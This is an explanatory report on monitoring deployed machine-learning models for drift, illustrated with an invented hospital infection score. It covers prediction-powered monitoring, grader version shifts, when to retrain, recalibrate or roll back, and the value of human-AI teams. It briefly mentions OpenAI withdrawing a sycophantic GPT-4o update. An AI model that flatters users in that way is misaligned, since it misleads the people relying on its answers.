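Prediction-powered risk monitoring combines a small number of true labels with many that a model has guessed. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the error rate in three parts:

error rate = η × (rate on unlabelled cases, by guessed labels) + (rate on labelled cases, by true labels) − η × (rate on labelled cases, by guessed labels).

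The number η sets how heavily the estimate relies on the guesses. Suppose η = 1 and a second model guesses which of 1,500 patients in the invented hospital have the infection. The score is wrong for 10% of these patients if judged by the guesses. A nurse then determines whether another 100 patients have the infection. The score is wrong for 12% of this group judged by the nurse's labels, but 9% judged by the second model's guesses, so the guesses understate the error rate by three percentage points. The corrected estimate of the error rate is 10% + 12% − 9% = 13%.

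If the guesses tend to be right, this estimate varies less from sample to sample than one based on the nurse's 100 patients alone. If the guesses are worthless, the method can set η to about zero and rely almost entirely on the true labels. The estimate is correct on average either way. Zhang and colleagues use it in a test like Podkopaev and Ramdas's, and the limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate the guesses are.

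They do need some true labels at every step, from cases that represent the current population and not only from patients with alarms.

In their experiments, each step brought one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. The researchers gradually added noise to images until the classifier's error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, and monitoring with true labels alone did so at about step 800. A label-free method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) raised no alarm in the period tested. When a language model began to receive harder questions, its error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, and monitoring with true labels alone did so at about step 530.

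The guesses shortened the delay by about a fifth for the images and an eighth for the questions, which is useful but modest. The researchers generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is more than most hospitals would accept. Better guesses shortened the delay further. For the harder questions, the average alarm came at step 450 with the strongest of five labelling models and at step 509 with the weakest.

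### Replaying a change on old records

Counterfactual model testing uses old labels instead of new ones. Leest and colleagues take past records with known outcomes, alter them to resemble the current data, run the model on them and compare its answers with the known outcomes.

Suppose the laboratory feed in the invented hospital breaks for half the patients, and the software fills in a normal white-cell count for them. The patients are also older than last year's. The engineers take last year's records and replace the white-cell count with the normal value in a random half. They then give more weight to older patients until the ages match today's, run the score and calculate its sensitivity. Running the score again with the original white-cell counts shows how much sensitivity the hospital would regain by repairing the feed.

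This requires the software to record its own faults, for example by logging each failed transfer and the age of each stored value. Engineers then know which variables they can still trust when comparing the two populations.

The researchers simulated faults in 12 public datasets and in three further cases: subscribers leaving a music service, the duration of trips, and loan defaults. Replaying both the fault and the change in population usually gave the best estimate. When data on subscribers were missing, for instance, this method's estimate of accuracy was off by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for adjusting the population alone and 13.5 for assuming that nothing had changed. There were exceptions, such as missing data on loans, where assuming no change gave the best estimate of the F1 score.

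These experiments assumed that the engineers had identified every fault. When four faults occurred at once and the engineers had identified only some of them, the estimates were worse, though still better on average than assuming no change.

In a longer example, the researchers followed the music service's model for 12 weeks, with labels that arrived after 37 days. The method's estimates were more accurate on average than those from adjusting the population alone, but the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled since the week before, for reasons the researchers could not establish. Whatever had changed did not appear in the old records, and replaying known faults on them could not reproduce it. True labels would have shown the fall, but only about five weeks later.

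### Declines that an average hides

Suppose 150 of the 1,000 infections in the invented hospital occur after surgery, and the score's sensitivity for these patients drops from 80% to 50%. The score then misses 45 more infections, which lowers overall sensitivity by 4.5 points. That is within the five-point tolerance, so there is no alarm even though the score now misses half of the infected surgical patients.

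Monitoring each group separately can reveal a decline that pooled monitoring misses. Li tested this by simulating declines in the quality of a chatbot's answers on a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline, even when it checked 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same amount of checking.

Monitoring each group separately raises the chance of a false alarm and leaves fewer labels for each test. A hospital that tests 20 groups, each with a 5% false alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in a single round, for the same reason that weekly tests produce so many. Li divides the allowed false alarm rate among the groups, which makes each test stricter. The surgical patients have only three infections a week, so even a large fall in sensitivity takes time to confirm.

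Monitoring by group also works only if someone has thought of the right group. Dolin and colleagues propose searching all groups above a minimum size for the one whose performance has fallen most, though they regard this search as an unsolved problem. Some group will always look bad by chance, so the hospital should confirm the finding on new patients.

Another proposal is to mark each prediction as right or wrong and test whether the joint distribution of patients' characteristics and these marks has changed. This test can detect that errors have shifted from one group of patients to another, even if the average error rate stayed the same. But the joint distribution also changes when the patient population gets older, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that predictions have become less accurate for any group.

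### Free text and graders that change

A summary is harder to evaluate than a risk score, which is right or wrong about each patient. A summary of a discharge letter can be accurate but too long, or be clear but omit an allergy, and two good summaries may have almost no sentences in common. Dolin and colleagues exclude language models from their framework, noting that the models' outputs vary at random and can contain invented facts.

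Human grading is slow, so many companies have a second language model grade the first model's output. Every method in this section can then run on the grades. But a provider may update the grader without notice, so a fall in the average grade could mean either a worse product or a stricter grader.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what happens when a newer version of a model takes over the grading. They had old and new versions of three models grade the same research proposals. A common belief is that newer graders are stricter, but the results varied:

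- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by about a third of a standard deviation.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a set of specially chosen proposals, but the difference was small and uncertain on the wider pool.
- Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. If a funder had selected the top 30%, replacing version 3.1 would have changed 59% of the selection.

The Mistral model still wrote a specific critique of each proposal, so someone who read a few would have noticed nothing wrong. It graded computer code without this problem, so the result of a check on one kind of work does not apply to another.

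Zhang and Yang distinguish three faults in a new grader because each needs a different remedy. If the new grader is only more lenient, a simple conversion can put old and new grades on one scale. If it ranks the work differently, someone has to grade the old work again. If it no longer distinguishes good work from bad, nobody should use it for that task. They propose a check of about 200 gradings to identify the fault before a new grader goes into use. They set the cut-off points after seeing some of their data, but the check also gave the expected diagnosis for two later pairs of models.

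A newer or larger grader may not be better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of one model family and successive releases of another. The only reliable improvement was between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up.

A planned replacement gives the company a chance to check. For unannounced changes, Li proposes anchors, which are fixed examples that people have already graded. The current grader marks them again at regular intervals. The product cannot affect these examples, so if the gap between the grader's marks and the human marks changes, the grader must have changed. One anytime-valid test monitors this gap and another monitors the grades of new work. If both raise an alarm, the rule attributes the change to the grader, unless the alarm on the anchors came much later.

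Li tried this on streams of 1,200 chatbot answers, regrading one of 200 anchors after every fifth answer. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader raised the marks by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Regrading the anchors detected the change in all 60 runs with chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 with summaries. A version of the CUSUM chart, tuned to a similar rate of false alarms, detected it in 8% of the chatbot runs and 40% of the summary runs.

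When Li gave the grader stricter instructions instead, the rule correctly attributed the drop in scores to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot answers, including runs in which the product had also got worse. But the anchors have to detect a change faster than the main monitor does. With only 50 anchors and one regrading after every 20th answer, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the grader had changed.

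Fixed anchors may not reveal a decline in a grader's agreement with human judgement. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that this agreement can decline even if the grader stays the same, because the work it grades has changed. For example, a model that grades short, polite questions as people would may do badly when users start to send long legal documents. The anchors are still short, polite questions, so the model grades them as well as before.

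People therefore also have to grade some recent work. Prediction-powered monitoring has an advantage here because it compares the guessed labels with true ones at every step. If people supply the true labels, the correction grows when the grader becomes too lenient or misgrades new kinds of work. The company would still get a sound estimate of how often its product fails by human standards, but it couldn't determine from the estimate alone whether the grader had changed.

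## Choosing the right response to a detected change

Sadeghian and colleagues object to the assumption in most drift research that the response to an alarm is to retrain the model, because engineers also routinely call in a colleague or go back to the previous version. A hospital has several further options, and each suits a different kind of change.

| Response | When it fits | Example from the invented hospital |
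|---|---|---|
| Carry on | The data have shifted, but any decline is within the tolerance | Patients are older, and the score works as well as before |
| Alert a person | Something is wrong, but its cause or size is unclear | Alarms fall by a fifth and nobody knows why |
| Recalibrate | The model still ranks patients well, but its probabilities are too high or too low | The infection becomes half as common |
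| Retrain | The relation between inputs and answers has changed, and enough sound labels exist to learn the new one | A new strain has been spreading for several months |
| Roll back | Performance fell after an update, and the earlier version still works | The supplier's new version misses more infections |
| Narrow the permitted use | The system fails for some patients or purposes and works for the rest | The score misses half of the infections that follow surgery |
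| Switch off | The system does more harm than good, and nothing else would help soon enough | Staff no longer have time for the false alarms |

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities without changing how it ranks patients. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) recommends it when a disease becomes more or less common, with retraining if that is not enough. Suppose the infection in the invented hospital falls from 10% of patients to 5%. The odds of infection fall from 1/9 to 1/19, so engineers multiply each patient's odds by 9/19. A patient with an old estimate of 19% (odds of 19/81) now has odds of 9/81, which is a risk of 10%. An alarm meant to sound at a 10% risk should therefore sound at an old estimate of 19%.

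Recalibration can't correct the errors caused by the new strain, because the score now ranks the wrong patients highest. Rolling back would not help either, since the older version was also trained on data from the old strain. Rollback is appropriate when an update caused the problem, as when OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

Switching off a system after a change gives up any benefit it still provides. After the new strain arrives, the score raises 700 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones per 10,000 patients. If a needless check does 1/9 as much harm as a correct alarm does good, the net benefit is 0.07 − 0.10 × 1/9 = 0.059. That is below the original 0.07 but well above zero, the value of having no score, so the hospital should keep the score running while it collects data for retraining. If the staff were so overstretched that a needless check did 70% as much harm as a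 correct alarm did good, the net benefit would be 0.07 − 0.10 × 0.7 = 0, and the score would be no better than having none.

### The University of Michigan switches off its sepsis alerts

The University of Michigan's hospital turned off alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had complained of alerts at levels that "felt untenable", according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, call the alerts spurious and say the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift.

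*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted sepsis alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so these counts do not show that it had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been right. The claim that they were spurious rests on the clinicians' judgement.

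The decision to switch off the alerts was defensible even if they were accurate. Nurses had little time, and many hospitals had designed their response to an alert for bacterial sepsis, a response that may not suit a patient with COVID-19. Recalibrating or retraining would have required labelled records of COVID-19 patients, and after a month there were few. Still, neither paper reports how patients fared without the alerts, so they don't show whether switching them off did more good than raising the threshold would have.

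Michigan could act quickly because nurses reported the problem and the hospital already had a committee with the authority to act. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that every hospital set up such a committee and a way for staff to report problems, and that the committee tell staff what became of their reports.

### Responses built into the system

A system can also respond to individual cases by abstaining, which means declining to answer when an input looks unlike the training data. Suppose the hospital in the example begins to admit children, whom the developers left out of the training data. The software could withhold its estimate when a patient's results are too far from those in the training records, or when several equally good models disagree. The screen should then show that no score is available, because staff would take the mere absence of an alarm as a sign of low risk.

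Abstention gives staff more work, so evaluators should report how often a system answers as well as how often it is right. At release, the score misclassifies 1,100 of 10,000 patients. If it declined to assess 1,000 patients who account for 300 of those mistakes, its accuracy would rise from 89% on all patients to 91% on the rest, but staff would have to assess 1,000 patients unaided. Abstention also would not help with the new strain, because the infected patients the score misses resemble patients in earlier data, so it would not abstain on them.

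Another built-in response is to fall back on a simpler model. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes its second version, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If these are missing, the software uses the first version, which needs only the scan. This applied to 29 of the 300 patients in their test. Only eight of the 29 had the disease, too few to show whether the fallback works equally well. The invented hospital could also keep a second score that doesn't need white-cell counts and use it when the laboratory feed breaks.

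### When retraining makes matters worse

A model retrained on records from a broken data feed learns the fault, so engineers should repair the feed before retraining. But faults can be hard to recognise in time. Sadeghian and colleagues check whether each input has moved away from its usual average or spread, has too many missing values, or has stopped changing. In their tests, these checks caught 99.9% of the records with obvious faults but only 0.5% of those with subtle ones, such as a change of units in part of the data. They had designed the subtle faults to escape the checks, but real faults can be just as hard to detect.

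Retraining is also a mistake when there are too few labels. Two weeks after the new strain arrives, the hypothetical hospital has seen about 40 infected patients. A model with 20 inputs retrained on those patients can fit them closely by chance, then do worse than the old model on the next 40.

The earliest labels may also be unrepresentative. A borrower can default after two months, but nobody knows that a borrower has repaid in full until the loan ends. If a bank retrained its model on the first labels to arrive, the model would predict that nearly everyone defaults.

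Waiting is also harmful, because the score misses about two more infections a week under the new strain. Alerting staff is therefore a useful response even before retraining is possible. They can lower the threshold or check patients recovering from surgery by hand until there are enough labels to retrain.

### The Retrain-Alert-Rollback study

Sadeghian and colleagues turned these considerations into a policy, published in November 2026, and tested whether it pays. The policy retrains a model only when three conditions, which they call gates, all hold:

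1. A drift detector has signalled a change and estimated when it began.
2. Labels have arrived for at least 70% of the training window, which starts at the estimated date of the change.
3. The model's recent accuracy is at least five percentage points below its accuracy before the change.

If the detector signals a change but either of the other conditions fails, the policy alerts a person and keeps the current model.

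A retrained model first handles one case in five, in a trial called a canary deployment, until 300 of its cases have labels. It then handles every case until another 600 have labels, while the old model runs in the background for comparison. The policy rolls back to the old model if the new one is less accurate by more than a set margin, if it does worse than always giving the most common answer, or if the incoming data look corrupted.

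To replace the old model for good, the new one also has to do clearly better on the cases that only one of them gets right. If the new model alone is right on a cases and the old model alone on b, the rule is

(a − b) / √(a + b) ≥ 1.

A result of 30 to 20 passes, at 1.4, but 27 to 23 does not, at 0.6.

The researchers judged each policy by its net utility:

U = correct predictions − Cᵣ × retrains − Cₐ × alerts − C_b × rollbacks,

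where Cᵣ, Cₐ and C_b are the costs of one retraining, one alert and one rollback, in units of one correct prediction. They set the cost of an alert at 5% of the cost of retraining, and that of a rollback at 20%.

An example shows why the best policy depends on the cost of retraining. Suppose the new strain arrives in the invented hospital on January 1. With no response, the score is correct for 8,700 of the year's 10,000 patients. The detector fires five times, once for the strain and four times falsely. Retraining every time raises the number of correct predictions to 8,850. A graduated policy retrains once and sends four alerts, but the gates and the trial take time, so it reaches only 8,800. It costs Cᵣ + 4 × 0.05Cᵣ = 1.2Cᵣ, compared with 5Cᵣ for retraining every time.

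| Cost of one retraining | No response | Retrain every time | Graduated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,700 | **8,825** | 8,794 |
| 40 | 8,700 | 8,650 | **8,752** |
| 100 | **8,700** | 8,350 | 8,680 |

The graduated policy scores best if retraining is counted as equivalent to losing between about 13 and 83 correct predictions. Below that range, its extra caution loses more than it saves, and above it, the decline is not worth repairing. The formula treats a missed infection and a false alarm as equally bad, but the invented hospital treats a missed infection as nine times as bad, which could change the ranking.

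The study compared the graduated policy with six baselines:

- never respond
- only send alerts
- retrain at fixed intervals
- retrain whenever the detector fires
- retrain whenever the detector fires, but with a trial and rollback
- retrain when the detector fires and the expected gain in accuracy covers the cost

The tests used 13 data streams. Eight were real, on subjects such as electricity prices, flight delays and weather. The researchers made the other five by inserting known changes into real streams.

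They had predicted that the graduated policy would never be meaningfully worse than the others, and would be much better when labels were scarce, the penalty for retraining was high or inputs were corrupted, but this prediction failed. When the penalty for retraining equalled the value of one correct prediction, one of the two simplest retraining policies (at fixed intervals, or whenever the detector fired) came first or tied for first on every stream.

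At higher retraining penalties, the graduated policy beat both of them, and the policy of never responding, on four streams, but only within a limited range of penalties on each. The range was 41 to 1,013 correct predictions per retraining on one stream and 237 to 961 on another. Four streams had no such range, and on the remaining five, whether there was one varied between runs. The baseline that weighs gain against penalty was harder to beat. Even with a penalty of 1,000 correct predictions per retraining, the graduated policy beat it on only five streams and clearly lost on seven.

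This is partly because collecting labels and completing the trial is slow. At the study's settings, it takes about 6,400 cases, or nearly eight months of patients in the invented hospital. Even if labels arrived within three days, it would take about five months. The policy tended to do well when changes were further apart than the process takes and badly when they were closer together, but the study tested only seven streams.

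When retraining took few resources, removing the trial of new models, and with it any chance of rollback, raised net utility on 11 of the 13 streams. The trial had rejected many models that would have been improvements.

Rollback also performed poorly in the test the researchers designed for it, in which they subtly corrupted flight records. On a stream of 539,000 flights, the policy rolled back about nine times per run, but its net utility was about 25,800 lower than that of retraining whenever the detector fired. The researchers attribute much of the gap to the smaller training sets that the second gate allows. Retraining probably also benefited because the corruption lasted until the end of the stream, so a model fitted to faulty records suited the records that followed. In a hospital, such a model would be wrong again once the data feed was repaired. The result is therefore weak evidence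 for retraining on corrupted data, but it does show that a rollback mechanism does not guarantee better predictions.

The graduated policy was better at avoiding unnecessary retraining. Before the inserted changes, it retrained between an eighth and a third as often as the policy that followed the detector. On a stream of poker hands with no known drift, it never retrained, while the fixed-interval policy retrained 379 times for no gain.

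Holding off on retraining makes more sense when retraining takes more work. In the hypothetical hospital, a nurse needs about a month to check enough records to test a new version, which is far more work than one correct prediction justifies. A website that retrains overnight and gets its labels without extra work can retrain often.

### Learning when to retrain

A program can learn from experience when an update is worthwhile, instead of relying on gates fixed in advance. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, used records of 120,000 flights to test such a program on a model that predicted which flights would arrive more than 15 minutes late. After every 200 flights, the program either updated the model or waited. Its reward was the change in the model's F1 score, minus a penalty for computing time and for each update.

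The method updated the model about nine times, in 1.6% of its decisions, and the model's F1 score averaged 0.21. Updating after every tenth batch gave 0.17, and updating whenever drift stayed above a threshold gave 0.15.

These scores are too low to support much of a conclusion. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so predicting a delay for every flight would have given an F1 score of about 0.30. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was about 51% for the learned policy, hardly better than chance. The study shows that a program can learn to update less often, but not whether a useful model would remain useful with fewer updates.

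In Valli V and Ji's most informative result, rewarding the program for gains in accuracy instead of F1 led it to make 169 updates instead of eight, and the F1 score fell from 0.23 to 0.18. Most flights are on time, so accuracy mainly reflects how well the model recognises on-time flights. The program also had only two options, so it could not request help or undo an update.

### How small declines add up

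A hospital may accept an update that is slightly worse in one respect because it is better in another. If developers compare each version only with the one before, these small losses can add up to a gradual decline called bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials, in which a new drug may only have to be nearly as good as the current one.

Suppose the invented hospital accepts any update that improves either sensitivity or specificity and lowers the other by at most two percentage points. The supplier's updates alternate. One lowers sensitivity by two points and raises specificity by one, and the next lowers specificity by two points and raises sensitivity by one.

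| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed infections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 90% | 200 | 900 |
| After 1 update | 78% | 91% | 220 | 810 |
| After 2 updates | 79% | 89% | 210 | 990 |
| After 20 updates | 70% | 80% | 300 | 1,800 |

Every update passes the test, but after 20 updates the score misses 100 more infections a year than the original and raises twice as many false alarms. Comparing each update with the original would have stopped the second one, which is worse on both measures.

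In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a similar series with a margin of five points. When they compared each candidate only with the latest approved model, about nine updates passed, and both sensitivity and specificity fell from 79% to 72%. When they compared each candidate with every model approved so far, about one update passed and both measures stayed at 78%.

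Comparing candidates only with the original model is not enough either. In another simulation, the candidates first improved, then alternated between getting better and worse. Many of the later ones were worse than the best model so far but still acceptable next to the original, so the policy approved them and lost part of the earlier gains. Sensitivity ended at 75%, versus 80% for the policies that compared candidates with every approved model.

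Never updating a model can be far worse than retraining it. In a simulation that began with a model fitted to 20 patients, sensitivity stayed at 57% without updates but reached 95% when developers retrained the model as records accumulated.

Feng and colleagues designed the stricter tests for a population that stays the same. When they let the candidates' relative performance change over time, one of the strict policies approved bad updates that happened to look good at the time of the test. Average sensitivity was 69%, compared with 71% for a model with no updates. The tests also have to become stricter as updates accumulate, or bad updates will eventually pass.

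### Predetermined change control plans

Medical regulators traditionally approved a fixed model and required a new application for any significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval in advance for specified updates. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, recommends that a plan contain three parts:

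- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their likely effects

The FDA expects a manufacturer's plan for changing an AI medical device to include methods for data management, retraining, performance evaluation and updates. It reviews the plan with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

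A plan can authorize only limited changes. In a parallel draft for all medical devices, quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA asks for "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". A hospital's supplier could plan to retrain a score on new records every year, but it could hardly specify in advance the right response to an unknown disease.

Most manufacturers have not used this option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 17%, had a plan. Manufacturers with a plan may never have updated their devices under it.

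Fibresolve was updated under a plan that required the second version to meet the same targets as the authorised first version, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, and to be no more than ten percentage points worse than it on either measure. In a study with co-authors from the manufacturer, Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues found that sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. These differences could be due to chance, but the new version passed because a decline of ten points was very unlikely.

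The fixed targets and the comparison with the authorised version protect against bio-creep, though ten points is a wide margin for a test that finds fewer than half of the cases. The study also reused the original study's 300 patients, whose records date from 2005 to 2018. The comparison between versions is fair, but it can't show how either would do on today's patients. If the manufacturer reuses these patients for every update, it may also choose versions that happen to work well on them. Feng and colleagues avoid this by testing each candidate on newly collected patient data.

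### Automatic updates or human approval

The argument for automatic updating is that it is faster than waiting for a committee to act. If the hypothetical hospital's committee meets every three months, the new strain could cause 25 extra missed infections before the next meeting. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* also argues that one-time approval suits AI poorly because models evolve as they meet new data. Only models that keep learning in use evolve this way, but a fixed model can also go out of date as its patients change.

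Human approval can help because a program checks only what its designers chose to measure. Michigan's nurses knew that they were short of time and that their patients had a new disease, neither of which appears in an accuracy figure. But people also make mistakes, as OpenAI's staff did when they approved the sycophantic update. A person who approves dozens of updates a year may stop checking them closely, and their approval would then delay updates while adding little protection.

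Feng and colleagues suggest a compromise in which experts review the system thoroughly every couple of years and an automatic procedure approves updates in between. Automatic approval seems right for small changes of a known kind, such as recalibrating the invented score to a new infection rate, because the hospital can check them quickly and reverse them easily. Retraining needs more caution because someone must first confirm that the records are sound and that treatment has not distorted the outcomes. A program could still prepare and test the new version, and the committee would then only have to decide whether to release it.

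Sadeghian and colleagues warn that an automatic rollback may silently restore a model whose known faults were the reason for retraining, and advise keeping a person involved where the stakes are high. If the score in the invented example reverted to the version from before the new strain, it would again miss 300 infections a year, and staff would need to know immediately.

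## Judging what a person and an AI system achieve together

A committee that reviews an update to the invented risk score can see how often the new version is right. But a nurse decides what to do about each alarm, so the patients' care depends on her judgement as well as the score. The hospital has to test the nurse and the score together to find out how good the decisions are.

### Why the AI's own score is a poor guide

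*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared what two language models could do alone with what people achieved by chatting with them. It used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. In the main study, 650 online workers answered some questions alone and others with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Each model also answered every question 50 times on its own.

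Benchmarks often require a model to answer with a single letter. Scores from that format differed by 21 percentage points on average from the accuracy of people using the same model. Letting the model write freely cut the difference to 10 points. In the free-writing test, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama, but people who used GPT-4o scored only five to nine points higher than people who used Llama. A buyer who compared the models' own scores would have greatly overestimated the benefit of choosing GPT-4o.

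People's messages were vaguer than the full benchmark questions, which lowered accuracy. But people also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes for them to catch. How well people and the model each did alone on a question did not reliably predict how well they did together. The best formula Chang and colleagues could fit had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.63 with joint accuracy, where 1 would be perfect.

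Both models are now old, and newer ones may cope better with vague messages. But the problem also occurs among doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors who could use it 76%, and doctors without it 74%. Conditions at work can also make an accurate system useless. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the US National Academies, describes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand.

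### Three comparisons

The trial with doctors can look harmless or alarming, depending on the baseline:

- Compared with the person alone, the pair did about as well (76% and 74%, a difference that chance could explain).
- Compared with the AI alone, the pair did much worse (76% and 92%).
- Compared with the better of the two, the pair also did much worse, because here the AI was the better one.

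Researchers call a gain over the person alone augmentation. A gain over both is synergy or complementarity. If L is the loss, for example the share of wrong decisions, complementarity means that

L(pair) < min(L(person), L(AI)).

In *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*, Li and Nakahara (2026) defend the strict standard that a person and an AI system should perform better together than either does alone. They argue that if the pair only matches its better member, working together was not worth the effort.

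The right comparison depends on the hospital's alternatives. If the law requires a clinician to decide, the hospital mainly needs to know whether the AI helps the clinician, though a comparison with the AI alone would still show how much the requirement lowers or raises accuracy. If the AI could lawfully act alone, a gain over the unaided clinician is not enough to justify keeping both.

### Reliance in a hundred decisions

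Suppose a nurse has to make 100 yes-or-no decisions. She would get 75 right alone, and the AI alone would get 80. When they work together, she sees the AI's answer and accepts or rejects it.

| | AI right (80) | AI wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse accepts | 72, decision right | 12, decision wrong |
| Nurse rejects | 8, decision wrong | 8, decision right |

The pair gets 72 + 8 = 80 right. That is five more than the nurse alone but no more than the AI alone, so there is augmentation without complementarity.

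Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person accepts, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the person rejects, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, which the nurse does 90% and 40% of the time. If a is the AI's accuracy, u is under-reliance and o is over-reliance, then for yes-or-no decisions

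pair's accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

The pair beats the AI only if the nurse corrects more wrong answers than she overturns right ones. Here she does eight of each. If she accepted only six of the wrong answers, the pair would get 86 right. Being more suspicious of every answer would not help. If she rejected half of all the AI's answers at random, over-reliance and the pair's accuracy would both fall to 50%.

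The pair can gain more if the nurse and the AI make different mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, she is also wrong in 25% of the 20 cases the AI gets wrong, which is five cases, so she could get 95 right if she always knew which answer to believe. If she is wrong in all 20, she can get at most 80 right by choosing between their answers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people and AI may make related errors because they draw on the same literature, data and assumptions.

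If the nurse's errors are unrelated to the AI's, she would correctly decide 15 of the 20 cases that the AI gets wrong when working alone. With the AI's advice she decides only eight of them correctly, so the advice leads to seven fewer correct decisions on these cases and 12 more on the others. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which 1,621 people received written AI advice but could not reply to it. People with the advice did worse than people without it on every question that the AI got wrong.

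The benefit therefore depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI in the example fell from 80% to 70% accuracy and the nurse's habits stayed the same, the pair would get 75 right, and the advice would no longer help her. The pair's accuracy would fall by only five points, so a hospital that monitored only the joint result would see half of the AI's decline.

Reliance rates are harder to measure in real use. A nurse who accepts the AI's answer may have reached the same answer herself, so her acceptance does not prove that the AI influenced the decision. Researchers can ask people to answer before seeing the AI's answer, as Chang and colleagues did with half of their participants, but answering first may change how people use the advice. Successful treatment also distorts the rates. If an alarm leads staff to prevent an infection, the records show a false alarm, and the nurse who accepted it appears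 to have relied on the AI too much.

### What the experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, which express differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

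In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, pairs of a person and an AI system fell 0.27 short of the better member. In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, they were 0.19 ahead. That lead could be due to chance, as it came from only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Who was better alone mattered more. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. One study that Vaccaro and colleagues cite used the same design for three tasks, including these two:

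| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain both rows, though the experiments were not designed to test it. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision, so the results provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the work.

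The "better of the two" is also a harsh baseline, because researchers pick it after seeing the results. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will still score higher by chance, and the pair then has to beat that higher score.

The same three researchers have since built *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents keep up to date by finding new papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. It covers only generative AI, which was rare in the earlier studies.

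| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair compared with person alone | +0.64 (370 effect sizes) | +0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

So the pattern held with a new kind of AI and an almost entirely new set of studies. In the newer analysis, the comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone is much less certain than the comparison with the person alone, because fewer than one in ten of the effect sizes included a measurement of the AI alone. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. The agents may also have made mistakes. An AI model from another developer rechecked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 83% of the decisions made after a full reading about which papers to include, and it found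 no errors in the numbers.

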